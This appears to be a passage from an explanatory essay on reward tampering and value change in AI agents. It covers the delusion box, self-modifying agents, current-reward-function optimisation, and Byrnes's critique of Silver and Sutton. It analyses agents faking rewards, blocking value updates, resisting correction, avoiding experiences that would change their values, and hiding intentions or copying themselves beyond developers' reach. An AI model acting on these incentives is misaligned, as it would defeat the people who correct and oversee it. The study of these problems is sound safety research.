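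Small errors in the ratings could have a similar effect. Suppose people's values never change, but the agent's estimate of each judge's verdict contains a small independent error. With ten later judges, an action meets the first condition only if the earliest estimate is the highest of the eleven, which has about a 9% chance. The other two conditions would reject about half of all actions if errors were equally likely in either direction. A practical version would have to tolerate small positive δs, but this would also allow small manipulations.

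Slow changes are hard to catch because the test relies on judges who have already changed. If a robot's remarks gradually change its owner's taste over a year, they pass the test for most of that year. The agent later recomputes the remarks' values, but by then it has learned from the earlier values and acted on them.

Even perfect judgments of past actions help only if the agent applies them to new situations. Suppose the robot has tried to persuade its owner by talking and has learned that this gets 0, but has never tried choosing which articles the owner reads. The model that explains its past may not treat the two as similar. Hibbard acknowledges that success depends on how accurately the model generalises from past to future, and finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will do so accurately. The 2015 paper suggests estimating the probability of failure instead.

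### The limits of a proof

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* does give a version of the test to which Proposition 8.1 applies. This version builds the chosen condition into an ordinary utility function, which assigns 0 to any history in which a past action fails the condition. An agent with this function and enough computing power would not choose to remove the test. But after a single failure, every possible future could have a utility of 0 for as long as the failure remained in the record, leaving the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

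The self-modelling agent violates several of the proof's assumptions. It can only approximate its calculations, and it learns values from the past instead of calculating them by looking ahead. Other things in the world can alter it directly, and it may choose some actions at random so that rivals can't predict them. Hibbard suggests letting the agent act only once its estimated errors are small enough, and excluding actions that directly edit its program. He concedes that no simple filter could also exclude indirect methods, such as building another agent to do the editing, so the design must still remove the agent's motive to edit its program. Hibbard also considers the proposal's complexity a weakness, since it combines eight parts and is likely to contain errors.

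The δ test probably does not remove the agent's motive to block updates. Suppose the owner's taste is about to shift from fast vacuuming to quiet, and the robot blocks its updates and keeps vacuuming fast. By the owner's earlier taste, the following months are worth 0.9, whereas they would have been worth 0.6 if the robot had accepted the updates and switched to quiet vacuuming. By the owner's later taste, the fast months are worth only 0.3 because of the noise. With the later taste, δ is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so blocking the updates passes the test and keeps its value of 0.9. An agent that had ever blocked an update, or could generalise from similar actions, might learn that blocking leads to higher value.

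This would not happen if the earlier owner wanted the robot to adapt to later tastes and rated the quiet months more highly for that reason. In the 2019 essay, Hibbard raises the question of how people today would value futures in which their own values are changed, and calls it interesting, but does not answer it. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* doesn't depend on the answer, because it gives the agent a small bonus for accepting an update, regardless of what its current values favour. The method only addresses whether an agent allows updates, so designers would still have to decide whose values each update should contain.

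## Agents that can alter their reward function or reward signal

Hibbard's agent had a motive to block changes that its own program prescribed. An agent may also be able to alter its reward function or reward signal in ways that nobody prescribed. The sock robot could rewrite its reward function so that every room counts as tidy, or it could tape a photograph of a tidy room over its camera, which would change the reward signal but not the function. Either way, it would receive full reward without picking up any socks, and it would keep learning from that reward.

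### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this danger with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of the world. At every step, the agent acts on the world and also writes a program for the box. The program can replace anything the agent was about to observe, including its reward. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box.

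| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, if faking the observations is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
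| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because the output of its own program teaches it little |

An agent may not be sure that the box exists. Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent gives it a probability of p, and honest work in a world with a box would earn an average reward of r̄. Programming the box earns at least p on average. Honest work earns at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), even if it always earns the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

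p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is about 67% if r̄ is 0.5, and 91% if r̄ is 0.9. The goal-seeking agent can have a much lower threshold because its utility halves with every step of delay. If putting the socks away takes ten steps and faking the sight of them in the basket takes one, the agent uses the box when p exceeds 2^(1 − 10), or 1 in 512.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and only some have full proofs. For the knowledge-seeking agent, they argue from a version that already knows how its environment works and expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the conditions that the box can't produce truly random observations and that the agent can't yet predict the environment. Without the first condition, the box might keep surprising the agent indefinitely.

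The reinforcement-learning agent needs to fake only its reward, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, so they no longer can. This difference also affects whether engineers can repair a robot's replay buffer by relabelling the rewards. If the robot faked only its rewards, the stored observations are true and relabelling works. But if it taped a photograph of a tidy room over its camera, the stored observations show a tidy room, and relabelling would give them the maximum reward again.

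An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 may still lose that reward if other people can change its program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only alternative program does nothing and earns 0. Because the agent gets the full reward only while its program stays intact, it maximises reward by surviving as long as possible. Such an agent would have a strong motive to stop engineers from repairing it.

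Simple learners can also start to tamper by trial and error, without planning to. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents earned a capped reward for keeping an internal signal high. When they could refill the signal directly, all 80 agents, across four versions of the task, tampered with it. In one version only 1 of 20 agents solved the task, and in another none of the 20 did, whereas all 20 solved each of these versions when tampering was impossible. Capping the reward didn't prevent tampering, but a modest penalty for resetting the signal got agents working on the task again.

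### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

Hibbard addressed the delusion box with a utility function computed from a model of the world, so that a fake observation has no value in itself. But *Model-based Utility Functions* raises the possibility that the agent could replace this function with one that makes the box attractive. The paper's Proposition 4, an earlier version of Proposition 8.1, rules this out for an ideal agent that evaluates the future correctly.

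*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares agents that choose, at each step, both an action and the utility function they will have at the next step. The agents differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future, and in whether they foresee that a new function will change their later actions.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Does it foresee its changed actions? | Effect |
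|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either way | Seeks to change its function |
| Ignorant | The current one | No | Is indifferent to changing it |
| Realistic | The current one | Yes | Avoids harmful changes |

Suppose the sock robot has two cleaning sessions ahead and can put away 80% of the socks in each, for a utility of 0.8 per session. Its settings panel has a button that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Pressing the button takes no time and doesn't affect the robot's behaviour until the second session. If the robot pressed it, it would do nothing in that session, because every outcome would score the same.

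A hedonistic robot scores both sessions with the function it will have after pressing the button. Pressing is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and not pressing is worth 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so it presses the button.

An ignorant robot scores both sessions with its current function and assumes it will clean in both, whether or not it presses the button. Both choices are therefore worth 1.6, so the robot is indifferent to the button and might press it by accident when it rolls toward a sock.

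A realistic robot also uses its current function, but predicts that it will stop cleaning if it presses the button. Pressing the button is worth 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, so the robot doesn't press it.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it will change only to policies that keep choosing optimally by its original utility function. The agent's model gives every observation some chance of occurring, so a policy that would choose worse after any observation has a lower expected value than the current one, and the agent won't switch to it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code, and designers don't have to penalize self-modification. Hibbard proved his theorem for agents that change themselves only for a strict improvement, but this one holds however the agent breaks ties.

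Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this framework. A Q-learner changes its forecasts as it gains experience, but the rule that turns its whole history into an action stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't limit what the Q-learner can learn or protect it from misleading records.

The theorem that a realistic agent will preserve its utility function applies even when that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will resist designers who try to correct the function. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns about people's values, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

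The proof also holds only for an agent that calculates perfectly and knows what each self-modification will do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee fails for imperfect agents. The paper considers agents that sometimes choose suboptimal actions, have slightly wrong values, use an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future at the wrong rate. Self-modification can make an imperfect agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that starts with good values can gradually lose them.

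Discounting can let a small error cause a large loss when an agent can modify itself. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can earn a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the maximum discounted value is 10, and it sometimes accepts choices that are 0.01 worse than the best. If it can't modify itself, it makes a fresh choice at each step, so its losses stay small. But a self-modification that makes the agent useless from 66 steps ahead reduces the current discounted value by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01. The agent might therefore accept the modification and earn no reward after those 66 steps.

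### Scoring the future with the current reward function

A real robot's reward function runs on a computer that the robot might be able to access. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that a sufficiently intelligent agent would plausibly tamper with that computer, and that leading AI systems have already shown weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function without changing it, such as by pushing socks under the sofa. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the human feedback that trains the function, or the information the function receives. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar distinction and argues that fixing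 gaming requires a better reward function, while fixing tampering with the signal requires a system in which the agent can't control its rewards. Everitt and Hutter doubt that barriers will always stop more capable agents from tampering, so they try to remove the motive to do so.

Their main example is a grid in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds. Each diamond in a goal area earns 1 and each rock earns −1, but the agent can switch the sign of either reward by stepping on a tile. If it switches the reward for rocks, a diamond and two rocks in the goal area earn 3. Without the switch, the most it could earn with those objects is 1, by bringing only the diamond. An ordinary agent that understands what the tile does will therefore switch the reward for rocks.

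The proposed remedy is current-reward-function optimisation. The agent predicts the states that a plan would lead to, then scores all of them with the reward function it has now. If Θ_t stands for the function's settings at the present time t, and s_k for the state at a later time k, the agent maximises

Σ R(s_k; Θ_t)

whereas an ordinary agent maximises Σ R(s_k; Θ_k), which uses the settings in force at each later time. By the current settings, a diamond and two rocks are worth 1 − 2 = −1, so flipping the setting in order to collect rocks gains nothing. The method requires the agent to be able to compute the reward for a predicted state without visiting it. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs.

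The agent must still make some assumption about how it will behave after its reward function changes. One type of agent plans for a later self with different aims, while another ignores the change and plans as if it will pursue its current rewards throughout. The 2019 version of the paper calls them "TI-aware" and "TI-unaware", and the 2021 version calls them "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring". TI stands for time-inconsistency, as when an agent carries rocks into the goal area and then carries them out again because its rewards have changed. An earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), used the terms "self-corruption aware" and "self-corruption unaware", and called the method "simulation optimization". The two types correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016.

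The robot that jammed its settings panel was a TI-considering agent, because it foresaw that its owner's new rule would change how it cleaned in the second session. A TI-ignoring robot assumes it will clear socks under the old rule in both sessions, so it expects 10 + 10 = 20 if it leaves the panel alone and 9 + 10 = 19 if it jams it. These are the same two figures that Armstrong's compensated agent arrived at, but the TI-ignoring robot reaches them without compensation.

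### Feedback from an expert and a fool

The choice between the two types matters most when people are still training the reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent doesn't know whether its owner wants diamonds or rocks. An expert tells it the truth, while a fool approves of everything.

Suppose there is one diamond and one rock, and the owner is equally likely to want each one or object to it. If the agent asks the expert, it will find one object worth collecting on average, for a reward of 1. If it asks the fool, it will collect both for a reward of 2, although collecting both is worth 0 to the owner on average. An ordinary agent that treats the feedback as correct will ask the fool.

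A TI-considering agent with current-reward-function optimisation tries to keep the rewards it has rather than look for easier ones. Everitt and Hutter describe a variant in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it feedback. The TI-considering agent runs from both. If the expert catches it, it adopts the correct rewards and from then on runs only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it runs only from the expert.

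An agent that ignores time-inconsistency (TI-ignoring) neither seeks nor avoids feedback. It may receive correct or false feedback by chance, so designers have to make correct feedback much more likely. Everitt and Hutter favour TI-ignoring agents over TI-considering ones for learned reward functions, because an agent that protects its first estimate of the reward function can't learn what people want.

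However, a TI-ignoring agent only tolerates correction. It has no reason to repair a broken feedback channel, and it may do things that a later correction can't undo. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets a reward for each diamond and can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It starts the process even if it correctly predicts that its owner will want no more diamonds after the first million. It would also walk over the tiles that flip its own settings if they lay on the shortest route. Engineers can add penalties for such actions, but the reward function then has to identify those actions before the agent takes them.

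The argument for TI-ignoring agents also assumes that the settings of the reward function don't directly affect the rest of the world. Suppose the owner reads the robot's settings and unlocks the linen cupboard only if they include a penalty for torn sheets. The robot could then gain access to more laundry by adding that penalty, even when it scores the result with its current reward function.

### Model-based and model-free learners

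An agent that learns a model of the world can still learn to tamper with its reward. Many model-based learners predict rewards as well as states, and they base those reward predictions on the rewards they have observed. Suppose the sock robot bumps into its settings panel, and a fault then gives it a reward of 100 at every step. Its model learns that bumping the panel leads to high rewards, so the robot plans to return to the panel. If it instead scored the predicted states with the reward function from before the bump, it would find no benefit in bumping the panel, because the socks would still be on the floor.

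Relabelling a replay buffer uses the current reward function to score recorded states, much as current-reward-function optimisation uses it to score predicted ones. Relabelling with the function from before the bump would remove the false 100s from the robot's memory. But both methods rely on the current function being sound. If the fault has altered that function, relabelling spreads the error to every record, and the robot also plans by the altered function.

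For model-free learners, Everitt and Hutter suggest that on-policy methods may naturally produce TI-considering agents, and that Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring ones. If a new reward function led the agent to take an action that was worse under the old function, an on-policy update would lower the estimated value of allowing the change. Q-learning would still assume that the agent takes the best next action under the old function.

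The agent in Armstrong's grid used Q-learning, an off-policy method, and still learned to avoid asking its parents about its career. But its rewards came from whichever function it ended up with, not from its current one. An off-policy method therefore isn't enough by itself to prevent this behavior.

An agent that optimises its current reward function also has an incentive to use the delusion box if that function scores raw observations, because a photograph of a tidy room gets the highest score too. Everitt and Hutter describe agents whose reward function instead scores their beliefs about the world. Such a robot, if it knows it has taped a photograph over its camera, should still believe that there are socks on the floor.

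### Rewards as evidence about utility

An agent could also treat its reward as evidence about what it should value. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that tries to learn a person's true utility function u from rewards. The person gives a reward equal to u(s) for the resulting state s, but a faulty or rigged sensor may change the reward before the agent observes it.

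The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts the results of its actions, including the reward r that its sensor will report. C gives each candidate utility function a probability, and the agent updates C as if every reported reward were genuine. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions. This formula alone changes nothing. Once the agent has observed r, it keeps only the candidates for which u(s) = r, so the utility it expects always equals the reward it observes. It therefore has the same motive to rig its sensor as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

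Everitt and Hutter show how false rewards mislead such an agent with a chess example. One candidate function, with a probability of 2/3, gives −1 for losing. The other, with a probability of 1/3, gives 1 for losing. Both give 0 for a neutral position. With an honest sensor, losing has an expected utility of

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But it can also lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. Only the second candidate fits that report, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good. The plan is worth 1, and the agent chooses it.

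The proposed constraint allows an action only if B and C agree about the rewards in every state the action might lead to:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

If the agent loses with a rigged sensor, B gives a 100% chance that the sensor will report 1, but C gives only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves a 1, so the constraint forbids the action. With an honest sensor, both probabilities are 1/3, so the constraint allows the agent to lose, but the agent has no reason to.

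Any action that passes this test satisfies a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, so the agent can't expect the action to push its beliefs about utility in a chosen direction. Its value then reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The reported reward no longer appears, and the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, you learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking inside, not by deciding to look.

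A simpler agent could choose each action to maximise utility according to its current beliefs, then update those beliefs afterwards. Everitt and Hutter reject this design because the agent would want its later selves to keep its current aims, which would give it a reason to avoid learning. Their own formula uses the beliefs the agent will have after it sees the reward, but their proof covers only one action and one reward, so it doesn't show how the agent would treat evidence over many steps.

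The researchers also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor was honest, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always reported −3 and one always reported 3, the highest reward. There were ten candidate utility functions, and the agents could go straight to any state. The ordinary agent always chose the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent worked out its initial beliefs about utility from two states that the researchers guaranteed to be honest. Under most settings, its constraint then allowed it to choose only states with the honest sensor.

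In one run of the code, the constrained agent's first reward was an accurate reading of 1, which ruled out every candidate but the true one. The agent then moved to a situation with a reward of 2, the most it could earn with an accurate sensor. The test also allowed one state where the sensor reversed the reward's sign, but this had no effect because the true reward there was 0.

These agents never had to discover how their sensors worked, and a real agent would need much more help from its designers. The true utility function has to be among the candidates, or close to one of them. Designers must also supply enough examples of states where the sensor reports the reward accurately to set the candidates' initial probabilities. By Everitt and Hutter's lower bound, the number of these states must be at least the number of candidates divided by the number of possible rewards, so ten candidates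 and seven rewards require at least two. A candidate that defines utility as whatever the sensor reports is a particular problem, because it is consistent with every reward, accurate or not. If its probability is high enough, the agent again has a reason to rig the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter's later work on reward tampering considers agents that also reason about how feedback can become unreliable. An agent that knows the fool approves of everything would learn nothing from the fool's approval. But designers must specify how likely each kind of feedback is in each situation, including after tampering. The agent can't learn this from its records alone, because it never observes the true reward function.

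The constraint removes a motive for tampering but doesn't prevent accidents. If the sock robot doesn't know that dusting its camera will knock the lens out of place, B and C will predict the same rewards, and the action will pass the test. The robot will then treat the false rewards that follow as evidence about what its owner wants.

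## Silver and Sutton's proposal for agents that learn from experience

David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote the chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) for an MIT Press book. They predict that AI agents will soon learn mainly by acting in the world, and propose that users' feedback should keep adjusting the agents' reward functions as they learn. The system they sketch is far more ambitious than Everitt and Hutter's learning agents, which were tested in a world of 20 states, but its values also change with experience.

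### Rewards that measure consequences

Silver and Sutton argue that useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding. They add that an agent that learns from human judgements can't discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. As an example of learning from experience, they cite AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

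Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience that may last for years. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and exercise for many months, and a science agent could run a long series of experiments to find a new material. Either might accept a short-term loss to reach a distant goal.

The rewards in such a stream would be "grounded", meaning that they measure what happened after an action. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is judging it in advance. Heart rate, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels could also serve as grounded rewards.

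### A reward function that the user adjusts

An agent that maximised only one such signal would make a poor general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that changes with the user's goals:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. For this goal, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken.
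3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback fine-tunes the network, changing which signals it uses or how it combines them.
5. The agent carries on learning with the adjusted reward.

Silver and Sutton call this "bi-level optimisation". They give no formula, but a simple version would be

reward = w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + …

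where each s is a signal and each w is its weight. At the lower level, the agent chooses actions that maximise the reward under the current weights. At the upper level, the system chooses the weights that lead to the best feedback from the user. A few reports from the user can then guide a large amount of learning.

Suppose a fitness assistant can recommend a late-evening run, which scores 0.9 for steps and 0.3 for sleep, or a morning walk, which scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for steps and 0.2 for sleep, the run's weighted score is 0.78 and the walk's is 0.64, so the assistant recommends the run. The user sleeps badly and complains. If the weights then change to 0.4 and 0.6, the run's score falls to 0.54 and the walk's rises to 0.72, so the assistant recommends the walk.

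Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise those goals when someone exploits them. They also say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

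### Old records and foreseen complaints

Silver and Sutton do not discuss what should happen to experience scored under earlier weights. In the fitness example, months of records may hold a reward of 0.78 for each late run. Relabelling them would take little computation if the assistant had stored the original signals, since each record would need only a new weighted sum. But if the user complained of sore knees and the tracker had never recorded knee pain, the old records would lack data that the new reward function needs. The assistant's value function would also need retraining, which could be slow for an agent that forecasts rewards years ahead.

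A conflict could also arise in planning. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could plan with a learned model of the world that predicts the user's sleep, the reward and future conversations with the user. The fitness assistant might therefore predict the complaint and the change of weights that would follow. Under its current weights, each day of walking instead of running would score 0.14 lower. If it scored the future by those weights, it would have a reason to prevent the complaint, perhaps by asking for feedback right after a run, when the user feels best.

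If the assistant instead scored future outcomes by the weights it would have at that time, it would have an incentive to steer toward weights that are easy to satisfy. With all the weight on steps, a late run would earn 0.9, so the assistant would gain by encouraging the user to care only about steps. This is the motivated value selection that Armstrong described.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's feedback could also be viewed as the agent's one overall reward, with the network supplying intermediate rewards that help the agent earn it. Such an agent would have a fixed goal, like Dewey's value learner, and no reason to protect its old weights. But it would have a reason to obtain good feedback by any available means.

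### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement-learning agents with long-term goals. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die.

Byrnes argues that an agent could maximise any of the proposed signals in ways that no user wants. For example, a fitness assistant could force its user to exercise constantly, drug them to make them sleep, or attach their step tracker to a paint shaker. An assistant rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would give the agent a reason to force the user to give good feedback.

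Byrnes doesn't think adjustable weights solve this. He reads the proposal, though he says he is uncertain, as putting a second, smaller learning system inside the reward function to choose perhaps 100 coefficients. He calls the options a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every possible setting rewards dangerous behaviour, it doesn't matter how well the system chooses among them.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) adds that programmers write reward functions in code, which makes it hard to express what people mean. Silver and Sutton could answer that their reward function is a neural network, so nobody has to write out its rules. Byrnes anticipates this answer in his original post. Someone must still choose the network's training data and what it learns to predict, and the agent can exploit any errors that result.

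The snake-pit argument depends on the agent pursuing some setting of the weights to an extreme. Silver and Sutton expect the user to object, and the weights to change, well before that. Byrnes therefore also argues that correction will eventually stop working. Developers already fix a misbehaving agent by turning it off, changing its rewards or training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and to yield profitable products. But an agent that plans well enough would anticipate correction and work around it, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. It might hide its intentions until it had copied itself somewhere its developers couldn't reach.

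The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. A user's complaint can correct the reward function only if it arrives before the agent has both the ability and a motive to block it, and the chapter offers no method to ensure this. Rewards that covered only the next hour would weaken the motive, but as Byrnes points out, they would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

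### Replies to Byrnes

In podcast remarks that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system that detected people's distress would switch to a different combination of signals. He also says making this safe will take an enormous amount of research, and he does not claim to have the answers.

Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X after the post appeared. More broadly, Sutton thinks people worry too much about AI. In a talk quoted in the post, he objects that the AIs people fear "don't even exist yet". Byrnes responds that Silver and Sutton reason about future AIs from the AIs' algorithms in their chapter, so critics can do the same. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a conference that September that fear of AI was being encouraged by organisations and people who benefit from it. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the argument about reward functions.

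A commenter on the post suggested, more hopefully, that developers might be unable to build very capable agents without first solving much of the problem, because agents that exploit their rewards might write papers that look good but are wrong, or code that passes tests but doesn't work. Byrnes replied that a person could hold a reward button and press it only once a result had proved sound, for example after the agent's profits had reached a bank account and a waiting period had passed. This method could train a highly capable agent that cared only about getting the button pressed, and it would work until the agent could seize the button.

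### Rewards and learned values

Byrnes has in mind agents that use a learned value function to choose among plans. The reward function scores what has already happened, and those scores update the value function. An agent can therefore reject a plan that would earn a very high reward if its value function has never learned from anything similar.

Like Hibbard, Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medication that blocks the drug's effect, which is a way of editing their own reward function.

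Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, likewise distinguishes reward as a training signal from what an agent comes to want. On this view, a reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting socks in the basket might come to want socks in the basket, the reward itself, or both, and the reward function alone doesn't determine which.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that capable agents will need learned reward models because no one can write a fixed utility function for a complex goal. A function that counted the paperclips an agent could see would reward it for keeping paperclips in view. A function that counted paperclips in the agent's internal model of the world could stop working whenever the agent learned a better way to represent the world.

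Millidge thinks developers could correct a learned reward model with new data after deployment, but that new experience could also make it drift. An agent that starts out bad at a task may learn that everything is bad, and then never try the actions that would prove otherwise. Planning adds another problem, because searching for the highest predicted reward tends to find plans whose reward the model overestimates. Millidge expects such plans to be incoherent, which would limit how effectively the agent could pursue a harmful goal. Byrnes, however, expects the agent to remain competent because it keeps learning from what works.

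Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, prefers an agent that consults its reward function directly when it plans, as in current-reward-function optimisation. An agent that learns to predict its rewards may conclude that the signal from its sensor is what matters, and evidence that would rule this out is hard to find. Demski concedes that writing the reward function by hand is risky too.

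In response, Byrnes points out that a reward may depend on something the agent can't compute in advance, such as whether a person will be pleased, so the agent has to rely on a learned forecast. But it still judges plans by its current values. In Byrnes's view, the value function therefore serves as a utility function, which the reward function occasionally revises from outside. This gives the agent no automatic desire to tamper with its reward, but it may want to prevent the revisions.

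### How long the gap can last

A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that an agent would keep wanting things in the outside world. An agent might learn to want someone to press its reward button, but a slightly smarter one may notice the wire behind the button and want to short-circuit that instead. Byrnes agrees that an agent that had tried this once would want to do it again, but argues that before trying it, the agent would judge the plan by a value function that favours the button. It could understand the wiring perfectly and still regard cutting into the wall as destroying something it values.

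*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) similarly argues that a person who loves the moon would not choose to be fooled into thinking a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. A note alongside the passage contains the objection that people fail at this all the time.

Learning continuously should narrow the gap between reward and learned values, since each new experience updates the value function. Byrnes expects the gap to persist mainly for actions that can't be undone, where the update comes too late to help, and for experiences that the agent deliberately avoids.

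### Avoiding experience that would change one's values

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) calls this avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration". It can be good for the developers, since a robot that wants socks in the basket might stay away from a faulty panel that would give it endless reward. But it can also be bad for them if the robot wants to hide socks under the sofa, because it might then stay away from anything that would teach it to stop.

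The fitness assistant shows how strong the motive could be. Recommending one morning walk loses only 0.14 by the assistant's current weights, and a learner that explores at random would soon try it. But the assistant may foresee that the user will love the walk, that the weights will shift towards sleep, and that it will then recommend walks every day. Over a year, it would lose about 51 by its current weights, which gives it a much stronger reason to avoid the first walk than the loss from a single day.

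Byrnes's prediction depends on the agent understanding how it learns and caring about the distant future. For example, a campaigner working on a long project to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made them perfectly content with the world as it is, because taking it would harm the project. Silver and Sutton's agents could meet both conditions, since they would have long-term goals and a model that predicts the results of their actions. An agent without foresight would have to learn avoidance by trial and error, as Armstrong's grid agent did.

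Byrnes thinks avoidance is a very strong default but not inevitable. An agent may have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek change, as people do when they hope to become wiser with age. It may also want to prevent an update but be unable to.

In a discussion of Turner's view, a critic argued that avoidance can protect an agent's values only if its rewards almost always agree with them. An agent can stay away from a single faulty panel, but if its user rates flattering reports slightly higher than honest ones, nearly every conversation will reinforce flattery. Byrnes replied that a small advantage in reward may not be enough, because other features of training can favour honesty. The prediction is therefore more plausible when rewards and values conflict rarely but sharply than when they differ slightly all the time.

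How an agent should protect its desires also depends on how it is trained. Suppose an agent wants raspberries but gets a higher reward for blueberries. If each reward changes how much it values the food it has just eaten, it should avoid blueberries to protect its taste for raspberries. If training instead keeps whichever complete policy earns the most reward in an episode, the agent should eat blueberries so that training keeps its policy, including its desire for raspberries. Byrnes associates the first prediction with agents that learn continuously, as Silver and Sutton's would. In experiments, language models have sometimes acted during training in ways that help preserve their existing preferences.

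### Stopping some updates on purpose

Developers might also choose to stop some updates. According to Byrnes, the longer an agent trains, the more closely its desires match its reward function, including the function's mistakes. If the sock robot has learned to want tidy rooms, its owner could freeze that desire before the robot discovers that a photograph over its camera earns just as much reward. The robot could still learn facts about the house.

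People may have something like this built in. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain updates part of its sense of compassion only when another person is physically present. This would let people feel compassion for someone far away without unlearning it each time that person's suffering has no effect on them.

Freezing a desire has drawbacks, though. The result depends on what the agent happened to want at that moment, and ideas such as "tidy" or "human flourishing" may become unclear as the world changes. A person facing an unfamiliar case can consult their own social instincts, but the agent would have only the concept it had learned. Byrnes offers no solution and describes the choice between too much updating and too little as "pick your poison".

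A commenter on the essay was less worried, because language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing and later training. Byrnes argues that strange scenarios are a weak test of this ability, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A harder test would be a change as great as the one between ancient Egypt and today.
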